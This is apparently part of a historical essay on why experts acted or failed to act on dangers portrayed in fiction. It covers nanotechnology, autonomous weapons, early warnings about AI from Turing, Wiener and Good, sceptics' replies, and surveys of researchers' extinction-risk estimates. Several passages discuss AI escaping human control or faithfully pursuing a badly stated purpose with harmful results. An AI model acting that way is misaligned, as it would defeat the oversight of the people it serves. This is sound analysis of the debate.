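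The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. In their 2004 report, the academies found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, tiny grains of material that manufacturers were already starting to use. A substance can behave differently when its particles are this small, and earlier research on air pollution and asbestos had shown that inhaled particles and fibres could harm people's health. The academies recommended avoiding the release of manufactured nanoparticles into the environment until scientists knew more about their effects.

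The experts considered the dramatic danger, judged it remote and concentrated on a duller one. Bostrom's good-story bias would lead people to focus on the dramatic danger, so the experts either did not have this bias or had corrected for it.

*Prey* may still have influenced them indirectly. The sociologist Arie Rip studied what he called folk theories, beliefs that guide people in a field but that they haven't tested systematically. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (Rip, 2006) gives the example of scientists and policymakers who looked at the impasse over genetically modified crops and concluded that nanotechnology must avoid the same fate. They believed that the public first loves a new technology and then turns against it, according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a summary by the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines. Rip doubted that public opinion had followed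 this pattern even with modified crops.

Rip's most telling example was the fear among many people in nanotechnology that a film of Crichton's *Prey* would cause a major backlash. He thought they attributed much more fear to the public than surveys found, and called their condition "nanophobia-phobia".

The surveys available at the time support him. Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005), in *Imagining nanotechnology*, asked people whether nanotechnology would improve their way of life. In the United States 50% said yes and 35% did not know, while in Europe 29% said yes and 53% did not know. So at most 15% of Americans and 18% of Europeans expected it to make life worse. Most of the undecided had probably never thought about it. A frightening film could have turned them against it, so the scientists were not absurd to worry, but they had little evidence.

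Fear of a backlash gave them a reason to take the public seriously. Mody (2008) wrote in *The larger world of nano* that research on the ethical and social side of nanotechnology barely existed before 2003, but had its own journal and professional society five years later. *Prey* and Joy's essay came out shortly before this growth, but large government nanotechnology programmes also began then, and these would have attracted social scientists anyway.

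Some researchers also separated their work from the stories by calling the ideas in them fiction. Laurent and Petit (2005), in *Nanosciences and its Convergence with other Technologies*, distinguish the field's practical applications from futurist ideas that remain "pure fiction". This is boundary work, but it can also be accurate. The Royal Society had examined self-replicating machines before setting them aside, and that examination is a much better reason to dismiss them than their appearance in a thriller.

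### Killer robots

Of the five dangers, autonomous weapons are the most closely connected to famous films about AI. By 2007, journalists were illustrating articles about them with pictures from *The Terminator*. Yet the people who tried to ban the weapons spent much of their time distancing themselves from the film.

Concerned scientists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. One of its founders, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, argued that robots could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a distinction the laws of war require. The committee asked established disarmament organisations for help. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter reports that the organisations turned it down because of the hype around robotic weapons. They worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears.

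This is some of the clearest evidence for Joy's second explanation. The organisations feared that other people would think the danger was imaginary, though they did not call it imaginary themselves, and this fear delayed a campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, about six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events. She attributed most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers. The campaigners' reports to governments dealt with the laws of war and human control over targeting. For the public, they used a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham, and they explained in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator.

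The campaigners chose the name "killer robots". Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, compared this to accepting an insult and wearing it as armour. He thought people would be thinking about science fiction even if campaigners never mentioned it, so it was better to bring it up and then move on to the real weapons. The name made no difference to public opposition in Carpenter's survey experiments, but Carpenter thought it affected media coverage.

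Delegates from 87 countries attended a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Campaigners there did not mention *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in their speeches. The speakers who brought up science fiction were trying to dismiss the campaign. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

Campaigners sometimes used the films too. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter discusses a satirical video about killer robots that Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, had made in a personal capacity for a legal blog. Interviews also have a weakness as evidence here, because campaigners whose opponents accused them of believing in films had a strong reason to deny any influence. Carpenter partly overcame this by watching what campaigners did and reading what they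 wrote, but neither method can show why somebody first found the subject important.

American defence officials have used the same films to argue for building more advanced weapons. Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, who asked as deputy secretary of defence how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds objects that such talk makes people fear being the only side without these machines and distracts them from the AI that armies already use to process data and select targets.

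The campaign quickly got the weapons onto the United Nations agenda, but a decade of talks after the Geneva meeting produced no treaty banning them. The talks required consensus, so any participating government could block an agreement. Roboticists could not make armies give up the weapons in the way that scientists at Asilomar had stopped their own experiments.

### The conditions for action

The table compares the cases by four conditions that might have encouraged experts to act. It lists the two dangers of nanotechnology separately because experts treated them so differently, and it also includes AI as it stood when Joy wrote.

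| Danger | Mechanism stated by insiders | Observed event | Body able to act | Cost to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Gut bacteria carry tumour-virus DNA into people | None | Researchers themselves, then the NIH | A short pause and safer laboratories |
| Computer intrusion | Outsiders reach shared computers by telephone | Break-ins by teenagers in 1983 | The president and the Defense Department | Low |
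| Asteroid impact | Large objects cross the Earth's orbit | Ancient extinction; Jupiter impacts in 1994 | Congress and NASA | Ridicule, but also money for telescopes |
| Grey goo | Self-copying machines, which most experts thought remote | None | Governments and research funders | High if it meant stopping research |
| Nanoparticles | Tiny particles enter the body | Harm from asbestos and air pollution | Regulators of chemicals and workplaces | More testing and precautions |
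| Autonomous weapons | Robots cannot tell soldiers from civilians | No clear case before the campaign | Governments, which had to agree | Ridicule, and possibly military funding |
| AI in 2000 | Machines outcompete or escape people, by a disputed route | None | None with authority over research worldwide | Giving up part of their field |

Observing an actual event helped prompt astronomers to act, but biologists acted without one, so such an event was not necessary. There was a famous story about the danger in every case, so the existence of a story cannot explain why experts acted on some dangers and not on others.

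AI in 2000 most resembles grey goo, which Joy discussed in the same essay. Berg's colleagues could name the virus, the bacterium and the people at risk, but Joy could not explain in similar detail how faster computers would become intelligent, and many of his colleagues doubted that they would. Nobody had seen a machine escape human control. Government agencies paid for some AI research and could have attached conditions to their grants, but they had no authority over companies and laboratories around the world.

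Joy also asked for a much greater sacrifice than Berg, who wanted the field to grow and asked researchers to put off a few experiments that they expected to do later. Joy wanted people to give up whole lines of research, perhaps for good. A computer scientist in 2000 could have found the Borg terrifying and still seen no good reason to accept Joy's proposal.

Five chosen cases cannot prove that these conditions cause experts to act. Four conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in

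2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

ways, and five cases can illustrate at most five of them, or six if nanotechnology counts twice. Many other explanations would fit just as well, such as the reputation of the people who raised the alarm. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to judge a mechanism clear because experts acted on it.

The cases are also unusual because they all involve well-known fiction. In 1974, the year of Berg's letter, two chemists explained how gases used in spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, although no famous film had shown the danger. A fair test would start with a long list of dangers that experts had identified, whether or not fiction had shown them, and count how often the experts acted.

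## What computer scientists said about dangerous machines, 1950 to 2016

In 2000 Joy found few colleagues who shared his worry, but it is almost as old as the computer. Between 1951 and 1965 Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all warned that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and all three mentioned stories in their warnings. Over the next half-century, the computer scientists who rejected such warnings usually gave reasons, most often that real machines could do so little.

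### Two early warnings

Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, predicted in a 1951 talk that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human abilities. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, the outcome feared in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where a society has destroyed its machines so that they cannot evolve to rule it. Turing told BBC listeners the same year that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

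Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, published a more specific argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. But he also believed that human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

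Neither Turing nor Good needed a story to reach his conclusion, so their references to fiction do not show that it had worried them. Both noticed that the idea resembled fiction and took it seriously anyway, whereas Joy's second explanation implies that experts would have dismissed it because it belonged in novels.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the most detailed of the early warnings. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He began by entirely rejecting the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that somebody hasn't put in. People inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, so they scoffed at Butler.

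His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM's computers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then picks the move with the highest score. The learning version also reviews past games and adjusts the weights towards those that would have won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Although people had chosen the factors, the program learned their weights through play, and its opponents found some of its tactics original.

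Wiener then argued that people might understand such machines too late. He accepted that they could probably work out in principle what any machine was doing, but doing so might take years, and the machine would have finished long before then. He described a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. Its owner could have switched it off at any time, but he learned six months too late that he needed to, and went bankrupt. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because the body sends no information about its position.

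A fast machine is most dangerous when its instructions are slightly wrong. Wiener explained this with old tales in which magic does exactly what people say. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

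More than twenty years before *WarGames*, he applied this to nuclear weapons. A computer would have to learn to fight a nuclear war from war games, because humanity would not survive enough real wars to teach it. If the scoring in the games differed from what the country wanted, the computer might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

Wiener compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be intelligent enough to help but completely obedient, and he thought nobody could be both. He concluded that Butler's catastrophe came closer as machines became more capable.

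### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints extracts from its central passage, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. His replies bear on four of Wiener's premises:

| Wiener's premise | Samuel's reply | How well the reply works |
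|---|---|---|
| A learning machine can be original | Nothing comes out that nobody put in, apart from rare malfunctions | True of the rules for learning, but Samuel could not foresee the play that beat him |
| A machine may act too fast for people to understand it in time | It can do nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed | Poorly, because people can also fail to stop a machine they have instructed |
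| A machine may pursue its stated purpose in ways nobody wanted | Its intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules | Partly, because it rules out rebellion but not a badly stated purpose |
| Full intelligence and full obedience conflict, as in a slave | A machine has no will | Well, because a slave already has wishes before anyone gives him an order |

Samuel accepted that a program might rewrite its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only if somebody had told it how. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

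That choice leaves out Wiener's main worry, that a machine can do harm by following its instructions. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" has no will, and it floods the house because it keeps carrying water as the boy told it to. Samuel had a good answer to stories in which machines come to hate their makers, but it doesn't address Wiener's bottle factory, which has no such motive.

Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that it was a pity he had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified. According to Samuel, Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought computers would always be far simpler than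 brains. In another draft, Samuel added that Wiener had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones.

Samuel predicted that computers would take over many tasks that Wiener had thought in 1952 only people could do, but he still saw no threat. Better machines would not have worried him, because he thought that no machine, however capable, would have purposes of its own. Joy's fourth explanation, that software was fragile and showed no sign of thought, fits most of the later sceptics but not Samuel.

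### Did IBM play down its thinking machines?

IBM, Samuel's employer, had a commercial reason to want people calm. Newspapers had called computers "giant brains" since the 1940s, and a manager might hesitate to rent one that seemed likely to replace him. Two histories of AI, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), report that IBM's customers found thinking machines threatening. IBM responded by playing down its AI work and stressing that computers do only what people tell them to.

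The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests, because both historians relied heavily on interviews with people recalling events years later. IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, tells a livelier version about Nathaniel Rochester, an IBM engineer who helped to organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. In this version, Rochester came back with exciting news that frightened IBM's customers "right out of their wingtips", supposedly the workshop's announcement that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. But that prediction comes from a book that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon published in 1965, so it cannot have frightened IBM's customers in 1956.

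IBM supported AI research at first. Rochester and his colleagues contributed to early work in the field, and after the workshop IBM welcomed John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", according to a history from National Academies Press. An IBM photograph from 1959 shows Samuel at a checkers board beside one of the company's computers. The photograph illustrates a Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). The article opens with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines, all of which were evidently familiar to business readers.

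Samuel's publications are the best contemporary evidence of a reassuring message. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, listed IBM as his employer and began his summary by saying that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". This matches what IBM's salesmen are supposed to have told customers, but it does not show that IBM asked him to write it. He was still saying much the same in 1981, long after leaving IBM for Stanford University, so he probably believed it. Historians would need sales instructions or internal memos from the time to establish what IBM told its staff and why.

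IBM was again reassuring people about AI in May 2016, when it was selling its Watson AI system to hospitals. Fortune (2016) reported that the company considered fears of AI overblown. The issue had divided some of Silicon Valley's best-known figures.

### Promises that failed

By 2000, computer scientists had heard many predictions of intelligent machines, most of them from enthusiasts. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how these predictions brought AI money and then ruined its reputation. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell announced that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. They said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was magnificent but not scientific writing. Simon and Newell replied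 that they had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away.

IBM's Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 but beat him in 1997, the first time a computer had defeated the world chess champion in a match. It took forty years rather than the ten that Simon and Newell had predicted. In 1960, some of Wiener's friends had more cautiously expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years.

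In the early 1970s the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding because the machines it had paid for had not appeared. Moravec, whose book later alarmed Joy, recalled that researchers had kept exaggerating because they felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one.

According to Garvey, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum revived the field of AI in the 1980s by presenting Japan as a threat. Japan had announced a ten-year, $500 million computing project, and Feigenbaum toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. With McCorduck he wrote a book arguing that Japan could use AI to become the world's dominant industrial power. The United States responded with a billion-dollar military programme. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, pointed out that Japan's supposedly alarming ambitions closely resembled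 what Simon and Newell had claimed 25 years earlier to be close to achieving. The new boom collapsed at the end of the decade, and American computer scientists later described Japan's project as a failure.

Anyone who had worked through these two cycles had good reason to distrust a forecast of thinking machines by 2030, even one made as a warning. Joy relied on Kurzweil and Moravec, both enthusiasts, for his forecast, so his colleagues could reasonably treat it as one more optimistic prediction.

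### Replies to Joy

*A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) appeared about a month after Joy's essay. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and directed its Palo Alto Research Center, where Paul Duguid was a consultant. They thought Joy had "tunnel vision" because he described technology as if nothing else affected its course. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Neither side allowed for the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours that slowed nuclear development to a crawl. Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetic engineering. It had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but since then consumers had boycotted modified foods and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

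Brown and Duguid also thought that robots were nowhere near threatening anyone. Robots could not learn in any significant way, and Toyota was apparently considering replacing some of its robots with people. Computer scientists were about as far as they had ever been from building a machine with the language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. Drexler and a colleague, Ralph Merkle, had used computer simulations at Xerox to show that molecular machines were possible in theory, but no one had described in detail how to build one. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

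Brown and Duguid's description of robots was accurate in 2000, and it answers the weakest step in Joy's argument, from faster computers to intelligent ones. But it described the machines of the day, so it would stop being reassuring once computers could learn and talk. Their argument about society is also less reassuring than it seems. They credited Thomas Malthus, who predicted famine, and H. G. Wells with helping to prevent the disasters they foresaw, because people acted on their warnings. If so, people need such warnings, and Brown and Duguid did end by thanking Joy for his. People had also turned against nuclear power partly because of accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but a society can learn from an accident only if it survives it.

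The logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord later replied that Joy's argument about AI and robots failed. He said that the future might be dark, but that Joy's reasoning did not show it, and that people should fear what other people might do with robots more than the robots themselves. He was careful not to claim that the flaws in Joy's argument proved there was no danger.

Of these early replies, the Canadian science-fiction novelist Robert J. Sawyer's was the most sympathetic to Joy about AI. Writing in The Globe and Mail (2000), Sawyer agreed that thinking computers threatened human survival and that people should hold back their development. He was much less worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because he thought their benefits, including cures for disease and an end to poverty, justified the risks. He believed that consciousness could arise by accident in something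 as complex as the World Wide Web. As support, he cited early humans, who had lived for about 60,000 years without art or religion before suddenly developing both, with no apparent change in their brains. The analogy is loose, since nobody knows whether computer networks resemble brains in the relevant way.

Sawyer named earlier stories with the same warning by Arthur C. Clarke and William Gibson, and one of his own, in which a computer kills itself rather than risk turning against its creator. He also said Joy's essay repeated a mantra of 1950s science fiction, that there are things people were not meant to know. He thought the comparison with fiction was fair, but that Joy was still right about AI.

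### From the 2009 panel to overpopulation on Mars

In February 2009 a panel of AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1975. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, had asked them to consider whether people might lose control of computers. The researchers were sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" (quoted in Yampolskiy, *AI Risk Skepticism*, 2021). They doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. But they recommended more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems, so that these systems would produce fewer surprises.

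Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, cites the AAAI panel as an example of "AI risk deniers", an extreme faction that rejects any concern about AI. The label is unfair, because the panel asked for research on preventing unexpected behaviour. But unlike the biologists, who had agreed to postpone certain experiments, the panel did not think any AI research was dangerous enough to postpone.

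Public warnings became more common in 2014. That May, Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other physicists published an article in The Independent that began by mentioning *Transcendence*, a new film about a scientist whose mind becomes a computer. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" could be the worst mistake in history. If aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would not just tell them to call on arrival. In October, Elon Musk described AI as probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. The following January, thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter did not mention extinction, so a signature is weak evidence of whether someone feared it.

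The response was sometimes hostile. According to Eden, an American think tank called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" and a danger to the country's technological progress. Eden complained that critics were attacking the legitimacy of the debate, which is unusual in a scientific controversy.

Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most famous reply in 2015. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, though he allowed that there might be killer robots in the far future. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) also cites his view that the future is too uncertain to consider such problems usefully. Russell later answered, in a passage the paper quotes, that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but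 companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

In September 2016 a panel of researchers published the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The report tried to predict how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel wrote that frightening portrayals of AI dominate films and novels and shape the popular imagination, but are fictional. It said that, "unlike in the movies", no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon or probably even possible. Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intentions of its own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to soon.

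The AI100 panel shared Joy's assumption that stories shape how the public sees AI, and considered this influence a problem. It offered no survey or experiment as evidence, and surveys of science fiction viewers do not support the assumption very well.

### Two ways to call something science fiction

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary work in 1983 for the way scientists describe science to separate it from other activities. He argued that they do this when it helps them gain authority, expel rivals as impostors, or protect their work from outside control. For example, Victorian scientists compared science with religion when they wanted more influence over education. Boundary work is not necessarily dishonest, since a boundary that serves a scientist's interests can also be in the right place.

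People who call an AI danger science fiction may mean that it is far off because no one knows how to build such a machine. That is a reason not to worry, and new evidence can defeat it. Or they may mean that serious people do not discuss such things, which gives no reason and allows for no evidence. One way to tell which they mean is to delete the words "science fiction" and see whether an argument remains.

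Brown and Duguid pass this test. Without the phrase "Terminator-like fantasies of robot armies", their article still contains several paragraphs about what robots could not do. Yampolskiy includes the phrase in a long list of insults that sceptics have used, alongside "luddite", "technophobic" and "paranoid". Out of context, it looks like a label that ends discussion. Most of Ng's argument also passes, since he was making a claim about timing.

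The AI100 panel gave reasons to think superhuman robots were not coming soon, but its claim that they are "probably" impossible is much stronger, and observing current machines cannot support it. The AAAI panel's phrase "futurists and science-fiction authors" is closer to boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because it makes the idea of an intelligence explosion sound as if it came from outside the field. Good, who proposed the idea, was a mathematician who had worked on some of the first computers. Vernor Vinge, who popularised it, wrote science fiction but also taught computer science.

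People who warn about AI also draw boundaries around whose views should count. Yampolskiy compares sceptics with those who deny climate change, and he argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts because they do not specialise in safety. He concedes that "skepticism" is a fair word for doubts about future superintelligent machines, since the evidence about them is weaker and nobody can test such machines yet.

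These texts therefore partly support Joy's second explanation. Computer scientists repeatedly associated the danger with fiction, from Samuel's genie to the AI100 panel's movies. But they nearly always gave another reason too, so they probably would have worried even without the films.

### Absorption, profit and old news

Published arguments are poor evidence for Joy's fifth explanation, that discovery is absorbing, because a researcher too absorbed to think about the consequences would not write about them. The best evidence is a remark that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in 2015. He had just told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, and Bostrom asked why he continued his research. According to The New Yorker, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He continued his research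 despite seeing a danger, whereas Joy's explanation would suggest that he had failed to see it.

The sixth explanation, that nobody profits from publicising dangers, has more support. IBM's reported treatment of its customers is one example. Yampolskiy reports another. After a paper was published about people who might deliberately design malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted its authors, worried that it would affect the future development and funding of AI research. He also argues that researchers whose careers and shares depend on AI have an obvious conflict of interest. They do, but this does not make their arguments wrong, and people who run AI safety institutes also depend on donors who think AI is dangerous.

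Feigenbaum's campaign shows that some warnings can be very profitable. He publicised the danger that another country would build AI first, and the remedy was more money for his field. Joy's explanation needs to be narrowed to the claim that researchers had little to gain from publicising a danger whose remedy was less research.

There is little sign of the seventh explanation, that people were tired of a familiar warning. Turing, Wiener and Good had all issued warnings in the half century before Joy's, but Brown and Duguid mentioned none of the three and compared Joy with Malthus and Wells instead. Good had complained in 1965 that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the subject. Computer scientists were tired of predictions that machines would soon think, but that does not show they were tired of arguments about how to control them.

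### Was it reasonable not to worry?

Joy's fourth explanation, the limits of real machines, is the one that computer scientists themselves gave most often, and they had a strong case.

For forty years, computer scientists had repeatedly seen intelligent machines fail to arrive when predicted. The successes had also been narrow. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else, and skill at chess had not brought computers any closer to common sense. In 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people who worried about AI saw real progress in one part of the field and did not appreciate how much more complicated it would be to build a machine with feelings and intentions.

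Sceptics also doubted that anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. Michael Littman, an AI researcher at Brown University, said in a 2015 interview that designing safety measures for human-level AI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He did not object to raising awareness, but he thought safety work needed a real system to apply to. He also expected very intelligent machines to emerge through slow changes in society, which would give people time.

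Finally, an AI researcher in 2000 or 2015 who spent time on hypothetical machines would have had less time for problems that already existed, such as unreliable software, surveillance or autonomous weapons. If warnings about such machines proved false, people might also be slower to believe later ones.

These arguments are good reasons to think that the danger was not close. They are weaker reasons for ignoring it. Suppose that a sceptic in 2000 gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving within a century, and thought that it would then have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance would be

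0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

The probabilities are invented, but many sceptics could have accepted them. The result is five times Chapman's estimate of the chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth in a given century, which astronomers thought high enough to justify buying telescopes. A sceptic could answer that astronomers could count craters and knew what the telescopes should look for, while nobody could measure the risk from AI or say what to buy.

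If the future is too uncertain to plan for, as Ng argued, it is also too uncertain for anyone to be sure that dangerous machines are as far off as overpopulation on Mars. Turing's thousand-year estimate was vague, but he was at least honest about how little he knew.

The evidence about what machines could do was also changing. Brown and Duguid's argument in 2000 had relied on the inability of robots to learn. From about 2012, neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs much better than earlier programs could, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned partly by playing against itself, beat one of the world's best Go players. These systems were still narrow, so a researcher in 2016 could reasonably think that human-level AI was decades away, but the reasons that had been good in 2000 were now harder to defend.

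## Surveys and interviews of technologists, and the rise in concern after 2022

By December 2024, about half of the AI researchers who answered one large survey thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Well-known researchers who have explained their worry attribute it to what AI systems can do and, since the summer of 2026, to things some systems have done, rather than to films or novels. Fiction has, however, drawn some researchers into the field.

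### What AI researchers take from fiction

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 practising AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They combined the answers with existing evidence and found that literature played a part in six areas: research topics, choice of career, sense of community, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and imagining the futures AI might bring.

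In *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022), one researcher named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for going into cognitive robotics, the profession of Asimov's heroine Susan Calvin. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not supplied their ideas. A researcher who works on computing and emotion thought Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. One of Britain's major AI centres has named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a signal that she ought to read both authors.

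The interviewees mostly discussed frightening stories as something they had to deal with when talking to the public. They used films such as *The Terminator* as examples, or to start explaining why the films do not represent the science. The fiction that made them think about ethics was not always about machines, and one interviewee mentioned Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*.

Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and people who agree to discuss their reading are likely to find some influence in it. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard called the study a pilot. Because the interviewees were all AI researchers, the sample could include people whom fiction had attracted to the field but not those whom *The Terminator* had put off it. Interviewing more researchers would not correct this.

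Dillon thinks claims of direct influence are rare and often untrue or exaggerated. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, though people credit his fiction with inventing it. His fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who spent six months trying to design one, without success.

Accounts of famous technologists follow a similar pattern. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) used Herbert Simon's papers to argue that literature influenced his life and work. Big Think lists novels that technology billionaires have named as favourites. Jeff Bezos chose Banks's Culture series, in which people live in a utopia often run by powerful, benevolent AIs. Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing drones after Banks's starships, but by 2014 he was calling AI a threat to humanity's existence.

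These stories are closer to the *Star Trek* of Joy's boyhood than to the Borg. They suggest that fiction can make people want to build intelligent machines, as Kirby's idea of the diegetic prototype predicts, but they don't explain why many of the builders later became worried.

### How much risk researchers see

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked them how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

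AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026, from a survey it ran in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The table shows these results alongside those of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts described the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

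| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | Share giving at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | About 2060 | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 14% | 2047 | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 usable | 10% | 2042 | 51% |

Nearly half of those who replied in the summer of 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. ChatGPT came out several months later, so it cannot have caused their concern.

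The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 49 say 10% or more, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The mean, which does not jump like this, rose by only about two percentage points.

Expected dates changed more. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved about 13 years earlier, and in 2024 it moved another five. Many computer scientists had dismissed the danger because intelligent machines seemed so far off, and this reason was becoming less persuasive even to people whose estimate of the danger had hardly changed. The dates are unreliable, though. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could automate every occupation, researchers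 gave 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task.

Many researchers are hopeful about AI but still think a catastrophe is possible. Of those surveyed in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

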